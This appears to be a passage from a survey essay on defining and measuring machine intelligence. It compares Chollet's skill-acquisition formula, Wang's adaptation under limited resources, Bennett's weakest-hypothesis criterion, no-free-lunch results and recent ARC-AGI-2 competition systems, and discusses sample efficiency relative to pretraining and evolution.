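In *Towards A Measure of General Machine Intelligence* (2021), Venkatasubramanian, Kar and colleagues tried to turn Chollet's idea into a number a computer can calculate. They write the solution to each task as a diagram of connected steps, and measure a new task's difficulty by how much its diagram differs from the most similar diagram in training. They calculate experience from computing power and training time. They define priors to include everything a network has learned before the training in question, but treat them as a constant in their experiments. They tested versions of the language models GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, which had already learned from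 large collections of text, so the constant hides any differences in what the models had learned from that text.

Listing the priors, as Chollet did for ARC, avoids having to quantify them, but a complete list is difficult to make. Pfister and Jud (2025), in *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence*, point out that several ARC puzzles use the logical operations AND, OR and NOT, which are not on the list. Some puzzles use multiplication, which can be derived from addition, but it is unclear whether that means the list covers it. Chollet says that the exact nature of innate human knowledge is an open problem.

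Even a complete list would only state which priors a test-taker should have, and developers can train their systems on far more. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model received grids of numbers, with no mention of ARC or of colours, but in its reasoning it called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours that ARC assigns to those numbers. The foundation concludes that ARC data was well represented in the model's training, and warns that developers could generate and train on millions of similar puzzles. The colours are good evidence that the model knew ARC, but they don't show how much this knowledge raised its score. Without knowing that, we can't compare the model's efficiency with that of a person who has never seen such a puzzle.

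### The human-centred scope

Chollet wants to measure general AI on tasks that people can do and care about. He calls this approach anthropocentric and considers it "not only legitimate" but necessary, because he thinks intelligence always relates to some range of tasks. Human intelligence is itself specialised. People are very good at finding a short route through a small number of points on a map, but they do worse than a simple rule of thumb at finding the longest route. They are good at fitting shapes together in two dimensions, much less good in three, and effectively unable to do it in four. Chollet compares this with physical fitness, which helps a person run, swim and climb but does not equip anyone for the surface of Venus. He therefore rejects Legg and Hutter's attempt to measure all intelligence on a single scale.

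Pfister and Jud argue instead that a test can use any goal in any world, provided someone can measure how far the agent achieves it. On their definition, an agent is more intelligent the more efficiently it achieves diverse goals in diverse worlds with little knowledge. They propose testing agents in ten unfamiliar worlds, one of which could be a gas planet in a four-dimensional universe. They worry that building human assumptions into AI would limit what it could discover where human intuition is a poor guide, such as in deep space or the world of bacteria.

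Pfister and Jud's proposal makes the range of tasks much wider, but someone still has to choose the worlds. They don't specify how to measure diversity, and they admit that human imagination would limit the worlds they could create. Legg and Hutter face a similar choice when they pick a reference machine. Chollet's values ω_T make the choice explicit, but two people who care about different tasks can apply his formula correctly and rank the same systems in opposite orders.

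## Intelligence as adaptation with limited knowledge and resources

Chollet's formula does not penalise a system for using more computing power. Pei Wang thinks systems need intelligence because they run short of computing power and knowledge. On Wang's definition, intelligence is the capacity to adapt to an environment while having too little knowledge and too few resources for the problems at hand. A system has enough knowledge for a problem if it knows a procedure that solves it perfectly. It has enough resources if it can run that procedure, which mostly means having the time.

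### Finite, real-time and open

Wang assumes that an intelligent system is finite, works in real time and is open to new tasks. A finite system has roughly constant speed and memory, so it must decide how to use them. In real time, new tasks can arrive while the system is busy, and each has a deadline or at least some urgency, so a correct answer may come too late to be useful. An open system accepts any task in a form it can read, even one that needs skills it lacks or contradicts its beliefs.

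These conditions go further than Herbert Simon's "bounded rationality", the idea that people make reasonable decisions without considering every possibility. A system with limited resources could accept only the tasks it can handle, but an open system can't be selective in this way. Suppose the searcher has one minute for a box, a second box arrives after 30 seconds, and a third has a keyhole instead of switches. No procedure guarantees success, and the searcher has no way to choose which codes to skip or which box to leave.

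Wang defines adaptation as using past experience to predict new situations and dividing limited resources among the demands on them. It happens within one system's lifetime, so evolution doesn't count. The attempt counts even if it fails. If a system has learned from 20 boxes how marks relate to codes, and someone then changes the mechanism, its next guess will be wrong. The system has still adapted, because the guess followed from its experience.

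For Wang, the opposite of intelligence is a fixed ability, such as an animal's instinct or a computer's standard procedure. Wang's book *A General Theory of Intelligence* distinguishes the two by whether a system's solutions to problems change over time. By this criterion, all four systems in the box example are unintelligent once their training ends, however many boxes they open. Wang accepts that a fixed system is usually simpler and more efficient where little changes. Where everything changes unpredictably, neither kind succeeds, so intelligence is an advantage only between these extremes.

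### Why an agent with unlimited computation is not the model

AIXI, the ideal agent that examines every possible plan, has unlimited computing power. Wang argues that people don't consider it intelligent to solve a problem by checking every possibility and picking the best, and that every intelligence test has a time limit, even if it is unstated. An agent that can check everything never has to decide what to ignore, what to forget or when to stop. Wang's program, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS), makes these decisions constantly. It divides its time among tasks by priority and uses whichever relevant beliefs it selects at that moment, so it may answer the same question differently on two occasions.

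Wang also objects that AIXI's actions can change its rewards but not its environment. This is less convincing than the argument about resources, since the program that describes an environment can let the agent's actions alter almost anything in it. The argument about resources shows that a designer can't get from AIXI to a practical system just by using a smaller computer, although it doesn't show that AIXI is useless as an upper limit on success.

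Chen considers adaptation too broad a definition of intelligence, because some viruses can infect several species and tardigrades survive freezing. Wang's version excludes both, since neither ability comes from an individual's experience. Chen also objects that adaptation concerns the present environment and neglects planning, but Wang explicitly includes predicting future situations. A harder objection to answer is Chen's point that adaptation is a result of intelligence and doesn't explain the mental abilities behind it.

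In a reply to Wang, Crosby and Shevlin (2020) argue in *Defining Artificial Intelligence* that success at tasks should play a larger role in the definition. Otherwise, a system that constantly revises its beliefs but never completes a task, such as opening a box, could count as intelligent. Wang allows for degrees of intelligence, since one system may adapt more efficiently than another or acquire more forms of knowledge. But Wang (2022) warns in *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence* that even if some systems can be compared, it may not be possible to rank them all or find a natural unit of measurement.

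### The weakest hypothesis

A system with too little knowledge has to choose among hypotheses that fit its data equally well. AIXI favours the shortest. Bennett (2023), in *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest*, argues for the one that rules out least. Michael Timothy Bennett treats a hypothesis h as a set of basic facts that must all hold. Its length is the number of facts in it, and its weakness is the number of statements in the language L that contain all of them:

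weakness(h) = |Z_h|, where Z_h = { b in L : h ⊆ b }.

"All things are blue crabs" is short but very strong, because it rules out nearly everything.

The two criteria can favour different hypotheses even in a small example. Suppose a simpler lock has two switches and a lamp, and an agent has seen the results of three out of four attempts.

| Switch 1 | Switch 2 | Lamp | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| up | up | lit | opens |
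| up | down | dark | stays closed |
| down | up | dark | stays closed |
| up | up | dark | not yet tried |

The shortest rule that fits is "the lamp is lit", which states one fact. The rule "switch 1 is up and switch 2 is up" also fits but needs two. If we count only the four complete cases in the table, the lamp rule allows one and the switch rule allows two, so the switch rule is weaker. Bennett advises choosing the switch rule, and so expecting the fourth attempt to succeed.

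Bennett's proof assumes that all tasks are equally likely. If N cases lie outside the known task and a hypothesis allows n of them, the proof gives its probability of generalising as

2ⁿ / 2ᴺ.

Here N is 1, so the switch rule gets 2/2 = 1 and the lamp rule gets 1/2. This calculation counts a rule as successful if it allows everything that turns out to be correct, even if it also allows mistakes. But Bennett defines a correct hypothesis more strictly, as one that allows exactly the correct decisions in the task's situations. By that definition, each rule is correct in one of the two cases, the switch rule if the fourth attempt opens the lock and the lamp rule if it doesn't. So treating all tasks as equally likely favours the weaker rule only if wrongly allowing something is less serious than wrongly excluding it. That condition holds when trying codes on a box, because a wrong code does no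 harm.

Bennett's experiment is better evidence because it used the strict standard. It used strings of eight binary digits, four for the input of an addition or multiplication and four for the result. Each operation had 16 correct strings. Bennett removed the digit at the same position from all of them, and a program had to restore it. The program saw between 4 and 14 complete examples and derived both the weakest and the shortest hypothesis that fitted them. A hypothesis generalised if it reproduced all 16 strings and allowed no wrong ones. Bennett ran between 75 and 256 trials for each number of examples. The table gives the share of trials in which each hypothesis generalised.

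| Examples seen | Addition, weakest | Addition, shortest | Multiplication, weakest | Multiplication, shortest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 11% | 10% | 5% | 1% |
| 10 | 27% | 13% | 16% | 8% |
| 14 | 68% | 24% | 46% | 21% |

The weakest hypothesis did between 1.1 and 5 times as well as the shortest. The lowest ratio is well within the margin of error, and the highest compares 5% with 1%. The results for 14 examples are more persuasive, but they show only that weakness can be a better guide than length for two operations on very short strings.

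Weakness also depends on the choice of language, much as Kolmogorov complexity depends on the choice of reference computer. If the language had no word for the lamp, the lamp rule would not exist. In *Is Complexity an Illusion?* (2024), Bennett again assumes that all tasks are equally likely and concludes that no criterion is more sample efficient than weakness.

### Bennett's survey of definitions

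Bennett (2025), in *What The F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, compares the main definitions and sides with Wang. Bennett criticises Legg and Hutter, and also Chollet, for treating intelligence as a property of software alone. The same program behaves differently on different hardware, and people in the program's environment decide whether the result is a success, so a claim about the program's intelligence has to cover its hardware and environment too. Leike and Hutter similarly found that a suitable reference machine can make almost any policy look excellent.

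Bennett adds that Legg and Hutter's definition and Chollet's both equate simplicity with generality. That is true of Legg and Hutter's, but Chollet's formula gives no credit for tasks that the simplest fit to the training data already solves.

Bennett calls system A more adaptable than system B if A can complete every task that B can, and more. The speed at which a system adapts and the energy it needs also count towards its adaptability. An artificial general intelligence would be a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist, which includes planning useful experiments and learning about cause and effect. Bennett sorts the ways of building such a system into using more resources, preferring simpler models and preferring weaker constraints, and expects success to come from combining them. The survey also describes the arithmetic results as a "110-500% improvement", but those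 figures are the ratios from the experiment, so the improvement was between 10% and 400%.

### Speed of adaptation

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues (2026) argue that AI researchers should stop aiming for generality. They should aim instead for a system that can learn to outdo people at anything people can do, and can also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure progress by how quickly a system acquires new skills, because the number of possible tasks is unlimited and a checklist of skills would never be complete.

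Goldfeder and colleagues argue that even people are specialists. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but ordinary programs play far better, so he is good at chess only by human standards. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk object that the brain is general because it could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems with the time and memory they actually have. Wang makes much the same argument against AIXI, that we can learn little about an agent with limited resources from what one could do with unlimited resources.

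Their case for specialised systems is weaker. They cite the "no free lunch" theorems and argue that a system spreading finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each. But nobody needs a system to learn infinitely many unrelated tasks, and they acknowledge that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share a structure. They also accept that a broad system could match a specialist by developing specialised parts.

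Speed alone also has the weakness that Chollet found in skill, because developers can increase it by building in knowledge. Suppose one system stores descriptions of 1,024 lock mechanisms. It needs ten bits to choose among them, which the code of a single box can supply. A system that starts from nothing needs about ten boxes to learn a 100-bit mechanism. The first system adapts ten times faster if the new lock is among its stored descriptions, but can't adapt at all if it isn't.

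### Capability and efficiency as separate axes

A system that has stopped learning may still be very capable, even though its speed of adaptation is zero. Ng (2025), in *On the Definition of Intelligence*, imagines a language model whose parameters are fixed. It can't learn, but Ng counts it as intelligent in the areas where it still answers correctly. Ng therefore separates what a system can do now from how well it can move on to new tasks.

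Djordjevic (2026), in *Intelligence as Useful Structure*, makes a similar separation and gives each side a formula. Boris Djordjevic wants a definition that excludes crystals and hurricanes, which maintain order without being intelligent. What they lack is internal structure that helps them predict and control what matters to them. The first axis, adaptive reach, is a system's average chance of success over a chosen distribution μ of environments:

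A = E[S_e], with e drawn from μ,

where S_e is the probability that the system achieves the relevant goal in environment e. The second axis, acquisition efficiency, is the useful structure a system gains per unit of energy it dissipates while learning:

I_eff = ΔC_u / W_diss.

C_u is the information in the system's internal state about what matters for the goal, beyond what its recent observations already provide. A finished system gains no more structure, so its acquisition efficiency is zero, but its reach can still be high.

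Djordjevic illustrates this with a task in which one binary digit determines the right action and a second is irrelevant. Three agents each train on eight rounds, and a simulation then estimates their reach over 1,000 environments with one to four irrelevant digits. Djordjevic measures efficiency relative to the minimum energy physically required to erase a bit.

| Agent | Stored | Useful | Efficiency | Reach | Training accuracy |
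|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learns the rule | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0.0625 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Memorises every case | 2 bits | 1 bit | 0.0417 | 0.54 | 100% |
| Memorises the irrelevant digit | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0 | 0.00 | 50% |

The first two agents perform equally well in training, but the one that memorised every case has about half the reach. The difference in efficiency is less informative because it follows from Djordjevic's assumption that the larger memory needs three erasures per round instead of two. Djordjevic acknowledges that nobody yet has a general way to estimate C_u for a real system.

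The two axes also avoid an awkward consequence of Wang's definition. The finished policy learner has zero efficiency but opens every new box, so its reach is high if μ contains only such boxes. Wang would call it unintelligent, whereas Djordjevic would report both numbers without combining them. The drawback is that if two systems are each ahead on one axis, nothing determines which is more intelligent overall.

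### Which goals the adaptation serves

Djordjevic's measure gives the model learner no credit for knowing which code sets off the alarm if the goal is only to open the box, but counts only that knowledge if the goal is to sound the alarm. Djordjevic acknowledges that the goal is a parameter someone has to supply, such as survival for an animal or an assigned task for a machine.

Goldfeder and colleagues restrict their definition to tasks with "utility" but leave the word undefined. They mention economic value and agreement within society as candidates and consider the choice largely separate from their argument. But the choice affects the measurement, since it would determine whether a system that quickly learns to trade shares ranks above or below one that quickly learns endangered languages.

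Wang and Bennett try to do without an outside standard. In NARS, goals come mostly from experience and remain open to revision, so the system adapts to pursue whatever goals it has acquired. This suits a definition based on the attempt to adapt, but it gives no common scale for comparing systems with different goals. Bennett rejects the separation of intelligence from goals, and holds that a system's purpose is what it does and that its body already implies certain goals. This makes it hard to say that a system has failed. If a searcher sets off the alarm before it finds the opening code, its behaviour alone doesn't show which of the two was a mistake.

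## Whether search can replace generalisation

The computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued in *Generalization as search* (1982) that learning from examples is itself a search, through possible rules instead of possible actions. If so, the two families of definitions may describe one ability, even though search and generalisation look like alternatives in the box example, where the searcher opens boxes without generalising and the policy learner opens them without searching.

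### Learning as a search through rules

Mitchell's textbook chapter *Concept Learning and the General-to-Specific Ordering* describes a learner that starts with a fixed set of hypotheses and searches them for the one that best fits its training examples. The hypotheses that fit every example so far make up the "version space", which shrinks as examples arrive.

Suppose each box has one mark on its lid, which is large or small, red or blue, and a circle or a square. The learner must work out which marks mean the first switch should be up. It considers only rules that list required features, such as "red" or "red and large". For each of size, colour and shape, a rule can require one of the two values or allow both, so there are 3³ = 27 rules.

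| Mark on the box | First switch | Rules that still fit |
|---|---|---|
| Large red circle | up | 8 |
| Large blue square | down | 6 |
| Small red circle | up | 3 |

After the first box, 2³ = 8 rules remain, because a rule can require or ignore each of the three features on that box's lid. The second box eliminates "large" and the rule that ignores everything, and the third eliminates the remaining rules that require a large mark. This leaves "red", "circle" and "red and circle". All three predict that the switch should be down for a small blue square, which the learner has never seen, but their predictions differ for a red square.

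A learner can search a space of rules without going through them one at a time. Williams College's *Inductive Learning as Search* explains a method that stores only the most specific and the most general rules that fit the examples, since the version space (the set of all rules that fit) consists of these and everything between them. The search is complete because it covers the whole space of rules.

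However, the learner could make its prediction about the small blue square only because its search left out some rules. There are eight possible marks, and the switch could be up or down for each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. The learner considered only 27 of them. If it had considered all 256, 32 would still fit after three boxes. For each of the five marks it hadn't seen, 16 of those rules would predict up and 16 down, so the learner would have been unable to predict the switch for any of those marks.

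*Learning as Refining the Hypothesis Space* calls this kind of restriction a language bias and contrasts it with a preference bias. Decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of questions, can express all 256 rules, but the usual learning algorithms prefer small ones. Either bias can be wrong. If the true rule is "red or circle", a blue circle and a red square both need the switch up, and none of the 27 rules fits. A learner that prefers small trees will always have a rule, but it may pick the wrong one.

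Mitchell's description of learning as search is therefore correct, but it does not explain why a rule that fits the old examples should also fit new ones.

### The no-free-lunch theorems

In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready proved that no search algorithm is better than any other on average over all possible problems. In their setting, a function f assigns a value to each of finitely many candidates, and an algorithm tests candidates one by one without repeating any. For any two algorithms a and b, and any sequence of values y₁, …, y_m that the first m tests might produce,

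Σ_f P(y₁, …, y_m | f, a) = Σ_f P(y₁, …, y_m | f, b),

where the sums run over all functions f. If we judge algorithms only by the values they find, they all have the same average performance.

Montañez (2016) explains in *The Famine of Forte* that the result also holds for any smaller set of problems that is "closed under permutation", which means that moving a problem's values to different candidates always gives another problem in the set. Locks without marks are an example, because moving the opening code and the alarm code to other positions gives another possible lock. So no order of trying the codes can beat the searcher's on such locks.

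A similar theorem applies to learning, and a small example shows why. Suppose there are three inputs, each with an output of 0 or 1, so there are 2³ = 8 possible functions. A learner sees the outputs for the first two inputs and has to predict the third. If it sees 0 and 1, two functions still fit, one with 0 as its third output and one with 1, and any prediction is right for exactly one of them. The same is true for the other three pairs of outputs it could see, so every method of prediction is right for four of the eight functions, whether it predicts that patterns will continue or that they will break.

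A learner can therefore beat chance only if its assumptions fit the problems it faces. More computing power can't replace those assumptions, because the two functions left in the example fit the data equally well no matter how long the learner examines them.

The theorems give every function the same weight, and almost all functions have no pattern that a short program could capture. An average over all functions is therefore close to an average over worlds in which coin tosses determine everything, where nobody could generalise. So the theorems don't imply that all methods are equally good in practice, or rule out a single method that does well on every kind of problem people encounter. This weakens Goldfeder and colleagues' appeal to them.

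### How few problems suit one method

The theorems concern averages, so they would allow an algorithm to do well on most problems and terribly on the rest. George Montañez shows that this is impossible when solutions are rare. In his framework, a search problem consists of the candidates, the targets among them, and an "information resource", which could be a set of training data or the marks on a box. He measures success by the average chance that a single try hits a target. If a share p of the candidates are targets, an algorithm can have a success rate of at least q on at most

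p / q

of all problems. For the boxes, p is 1/1,024, so no algorithm can have at least an even chance per try on more than 1/512 of all combinations of marks and codes.

When only one code opens the lock, an algorithm given the marks has a total probability of 1 to divide among the codes, so at most two codes can get a probability of 1/2 or more. The same limit applies to a lock with a hundred switches, where two codes are a far smaller share of the total. An algorithm can beat random guessing by b bits on at most 2^(−b) of all problems.

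Montañez presents this as an answer to critics who say that real problems are not a uniform sample of possible ones. He argues that favourable problems are rare whichever distribution is the real one. But they are rare only as a share of possible problems, and the real distribution could still give them nearly all its probability, as it does when every box contains the same mechanism. Montañez himself says that an algorithm can expect to gain only if the distribution favours problems that suit it. The critics' objection therefore still holds, and the theorem adds a measure of how strongly the distribution must favour those problems.

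His other main result relates success to information. The average success rate q satisfies

q ≤ (I + D + 1) / I_Ω,

where I is the information, in bits, that the resource carries about the targets, D measures how far some targets are more likely than others from the start, and I_Ω is −log₂ p, or 10 bits for the box. Suppose all codes are equally likely, so D is 0, and the marks fully reveal the code on 40% of boxes and nothing on the rest. The marks then carry 4 bits on average, and the bound is (4 + 0 + 1) / 10 = 0.5. The best possible success rate on the first try is just over 0.4.

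The same calculation works for learning. Montañez considers a learner that must label 100 items yes or no with at most ten mistakes. About 2⁴⁴ of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible labellings meet this standard, so the learner needs roughly 100 − 44 = 56 bits of information (he gives 59). If its training data contain much less information than that, it will usually fail, however well it searches.

A blind search may take too long even with enough information. Ten boxes may be enough to identify a 100-bit mechanism, but a program that tested a billion of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible descriptions every second would need about 40 trillion years to test them all. Prior knowledge can therefore help both by favouring one of several rules that fit the examples and by directing the search so that the system finds any fitting rule.

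How much prior knowledge a system needs also depends on what it can check. The searcher needs none because a box shows at once whether a code is right, and wrong codes carry no penalty. The learner with three inputs can't check its prediction for the third before making it. Given enough time, search can replace generalisation for opening the box, but not for making the prediction.

### Refinement loops on ARC-AGI-2

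In an ARC puzzle, a solver can test a candidate rule on the example grids, but it can't check its answer for the new grid, and it gets only two attempts. Even if it knows the answer is a 10-by-10 grid, there are 10¹⁰⁰ ways to colour it. To succeed, the solver needs a rule that works on both the examples and the new grid.

Search was nevertheless the first approach to work at all. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) reports that the best entries in the first public competition, in 2020, mostly searched for programs, often in small, purpose-built languages, and that scores then rose slowly for several years. The designers of ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, removed the puzzles that brute force could solve. Its puzzles usually combine two or more rules, but at least two ordinary people solved each one.

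ARC Prize (2025) called 2025 the year of the "refinement loop", in which a system repeatedly improves a program using feedback. In a typical loop, a language model writes many candidate programs for one puzzle, the system tests them on the example grids, and the model revises them based on the errors. The loop ends when a program gets all the examples right. Jeremy Berman's version writes the programs in English, while Eric Pang's writes them in Python and builds up a library of useful parts.

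ARC Prize says that "refinement is intelligence". If so, the quality of the refinement loop should matter more than what the model already knows. Several results can be used to compare the effects of the two.

Adding a loop clearly helps. The company Poetiq built one around Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and the model's score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 31% to 54%, while the cost per puzzle rose from $0.81 to $31. Symbolica (2026), another company, compared three models with and without a loop in which agents write and run code:

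| Model | Without the loop | With the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28.15% | 49.58% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59.81% | 70.27% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.03% | 85.28% |

The search loop removed between a quarter and a third of each model's failures. But in two comparisons, using a better model helped more than adding the loop. GPT-5.2 without the loop beat Opus 4.5 with it, and Opus 4.6 without the loop beat GPT-5.2 with it.

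Imbue's *Beating ARC-AGI-2 with Code Evolution* (2026) offers similar evidence. Its method, which evolves programs over many rounds, scored 34% with models whose parameters are public and 95% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. A loop can also fail almost completely. SOAR, which trains a language model on the records of its own searches, had raised scores on the original ARC puzzles to as much as 52%. Trelis's *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code* reports that three months of work on extending SOAR to ARC-AGI-2 ended with a score of 1.67%, or two puzzles out of 120.

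ARC Prize's own analysis fits these results better than its slogan does. ARC Prize says that AI systems could reliably automate a task in 2025 if the underlying model knew enough about the field and the task provided feedback that a program could check. The loop uses this feedback but can't supply knowledge of the field that the model lacks.

### What the systems knew beforehand

A team called NVARC won the 2025 competition with a score of 24.03% at $0.20 per puzzle. The competition's limits on computing time ruled out long reasoning during the test. NVIDIA explains that the team therefore used large models beforehand to generate varied artificial puzzles, and trained smaller models on them. During the test, the smaller models trained briefly on the examples of each new puzzle, and had to recognise and adapt patterns rather than search through whole programs.

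CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, does without such preparation. It is a tiny neural network, with 76,000 parameters, that starts from random values for each puzzle and uses no data from other puzzles. It searches for the shortest description of the puzzle by gradually adjusting its parameters, which takes about 20 minutes on one graphics card. Chollet and colleagues report that it solved 20% of the evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 but only 4% in ARC-AGI-2. This is impressive for a system without training data. It supports the idea that a preference for short descriptions can produce generalisation, although that preference is an assumption Liao and Gu built in.

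AlexNot uses no neural network. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes it as an evolutionary search for programs that compress the examples. It favours short programs that make few errors, and it keeps a range of good candidates instead of a single best one. It solved 16 of the 120 public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-2 (13.33%) at $0.000035 per puzzle, more than 5,000 times cheaper than NVARC. Combined with NVARC, it scored 31.53% on the competition's leaderboard, which suggests that the two systems solve partly different puzzles.

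AlexNot combines search with hand-written pattern-matchers that guide it. These encode the "core knowledge" that Chollet lists for ARC, such as movement and counting. Nicky Case and Nora Danger supplied this knowledge themselves, so AlexNot learned nothing in advance. Not all of the method is specific to grids, though, since a variant also rediscovers equations in physics and biology from a few noisy measurements.

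Case and Danger remark that brute force could solve any task without intelligence, given unlimited resources. That is true of the boxes, where every code can be tested, but not of an ARC puzzle. An unlimited search would find countless programs that reproduce the examples but give different answers for the new grid. It would still need a rule for choosing between them, such as AlexNot's preference for short programs.

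Scores were far higher in the 2026 competition, whose results came out in December. Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25% on the hidden puzzles, in a test that EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) describes as offline. Faisal reports that three other teams also passed the 85% needed for the grand prize, and attributes the year's progress to symbolic reasoning and adaptation during the test. The best commercial models, which can't take part in an offline competition, did slightly better. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 95.8% in November.

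*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes in detail an entry that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. Several agents work on a puzzle independently, each writing and testing programs in its own workspace. Another agent then inspects their solutions and revises the answers. This refinement loop is much like those of 2025, but it runs on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open language model with 176 billion parameters. Much of the work went into compressing the model so that it could run alongside many agents on four modest graphics processors within twelve hours. One submission also used parameters trained further by trial and error. Frieder credits the result to many complementary choices rather than any one component.

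The systems divide the work between preparation and search very differently:

| System | Prepared beforehand | Done on each puzzle | ARC-AGI-2 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | Network design and a preference for short descriptions | Adjusts a new network from random values | 4% |
| AlexNot | Hand-written pattern-matchers and a preference for short programs | Evolves programs | 13.33% |
| NVARC | Training on artificial puzzles | Trains briefly on the examples | 24.03% |
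| Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's loop | Training of a large commercial model | Writes, tests and revises solutions | 54% |
| Frieder's agents | Training of a 176-billion-parameter model | Write, test and revise programs | 87.22% |

The scores come from different sets of puzzles and very different budgets, so small differences mean little. The systems at the bottom also searched more than NVARC did, so the effect of search can't be separated from that of preparation using the table alone. The comparisons by Symbolica and Imbue are better evidence because they changed the model and kept the search method the same.

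Useful preparation doesn't require a large model. Faisal mentions a network with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard, well above the winning score in 2025. The network didn't build on another model, but it could still have learned a great deal from practice puzzles.

In Mitchell's sense, all this preparation was search too, as someone who defines intelligence as search could point out. Training a language model means searching for parameters that predict text well, and NVARC's artificial puzzles came from a long process of generating and checking candidates. But those searches tested the parameters on text and on other puzzles. They found something useful for the hidden puzzles only because the old and new cases share a structure, and because the training favoured parameters that captured it. Even when the search happens earlier, the system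 still has to generalise from cases it could check to cases it couldn't.

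## Sample efficiency: what each definition counts, and what tests show

NVARC prepared for ARC by training on artificial puzzles, and Poetiq's loop relied on a model already trained on a very large amount of text. Whether this preparation should lower their scores depends on the definition of intelligence. The table shows which uses of resources lower a system's score under the main measures.

| Measure | Computation | Trials during the task | Earlier training data | Built-in knowledge |
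|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimisation power in bits | No | No | No | No |
| Optimisation power divided by resources | Yes | Yes | If it counts as a resource | If the effort of building it counts |
| Universal intelligence (Legg and Hutter) | No | Yes, through lost reward | No | No |
| Search efficiency K (Chis-Ciure and Levin) | If effort is measured that way | If effort is measured that way | No | No |
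| Chollet's formula | No | Yes, as experience | Yes, as experience or priors | Yes, as priors |

Wang's definition is missing because it has no score to reduce.

Whether learning was more efficient than searching can depend on which tries are counted. Suppose the policy learner needed 20 training boxes, and someone found their codes by trying one after another. That took about 10,250 tries, the same number the searcher needs for those boxes. If training tries are counted, the two systems are level at that point. The learner then needs one try per box, so after 100 boxes, including the 20 used for training, it has used about 10,330 tries and the searcher about 51,250. If training tries are not counted, the learner is ahead from the first new box.

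### How prior knowledge reduces the data needed

A standard result in learning theory shows how many examples a learner can save by knowing something in advance. Suppose it has a finite set H of candidate rules, one of which is correct, and it picks any rule that fits all m of its examples. Call a rule bad if it is wrong in more than a share ε of cases. A bad rule fits one randomly drawn example with a probability below 1 − ε, and all m examples with a probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). Since there are fewer than |H| bad rules, the chance that any of them survives is at most |H| × e^(−εm). To keep this chance below δ, it is enough to have

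m ≥ (ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

Suppose the design of a lock mechanism involves 20 yes-or-no choices, which gives 2²⁰ possible designs. A learner that wants to be 95% confident of an error of at most 5% needs

(13.86 + 3.00) / 0.05 ≈ 337.2,

or 338 boxes. A locksmith who already knows how the manufacturer made 15 of the choices has only 2⁵ = 32 designs left, and the same calculation gives 130 boxes. The locksmith's knowledge is worth 208 examples. Every further halving of the candidates saves about 14.

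This exchange works only if the knowledge is correct. If the locksmith is wrong about one of the 15 choices, the real design is not among the 32, and the guarantee no longer applies however many boxes the locksmith studies. The examples must also come from the same source as the later cases, so the result covers what Chollet calls local generalisation and does not extend to a new kind of lock.

The bound is also conservative. For a mechanism that takes 100 bits to describe, it gives 1,447 boxes. About ten would be enough if every wrong design gave unrelated codes, because each box would then eliminate nearly all the wrong designs. But the bound also covers designs that give the right code on almost 95% of boxes, and ruling those out takes many more boxes.

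Counting examples therefore can't distinguish a good learner from one that started with an already narrowed set of candidates. Evolution could have done this narrowing for people, and pretraining, the long first phase of training, could have done it for language models.

### Whether evolution and pretraining count

Warstadt and colleagues, who ran a contest for language models trained on child-sized amounts of text, estimate in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2023) that children encounter fewer than 100 million words by age 13. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models, released in 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). That is a few hundred thousand times as much text.

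Children also learn from what they see. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and has taken in about two megabytes a second through the eyes, or roughly 10¹⁴ bytes in total. Qwen3's training text is similar in size, at about four bytes per token. But children born blind also learn to talk, so visual data can't explain why children need so few words.

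Another explanation is that children inherit a head start. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, interviewed by Patel in October 2025, called pretraining a "crappy evolution", a practical substitute for the process that equips animals before birth. On this view, a person's learning should be compared with what a model learns after pretraining. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, disagreed in an interview with Patel a month later. He argued that evolution may have given people excellent priors for seeing and moving, but that mathematics and programming are too recent for that, and people still learn them from much less data than models do. He concluded that people have a better way of learning.

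Sutskever's argument is strong against the idea that people inherit specific knowledge of mathematics. Evolution must also have produced the better way of learning, but Chollet's formula would treat that as intelligence and not as a prior, because a learning method contains no part of the solution to a particular problem.

The size of the genome also supports Sutskever. It has about three billion letters at two bits each, or 750 megabytes, and much of that has nothing to do with the brain. The language model that Frieder used in the 2026 competition has 176 billion parameters, or about 350 gigabytes at the usual two bytes each. We can't have inherited anything like a training set. But evolution needed a very large search to find what we did inherit. Yudkowsky puts it at about 10⁴⁴ experiments. Human inheritance therefore took far more search than any pretraining, though it contains far less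 information. Chollet's formula includes neither the amount of search nor the amount of information.

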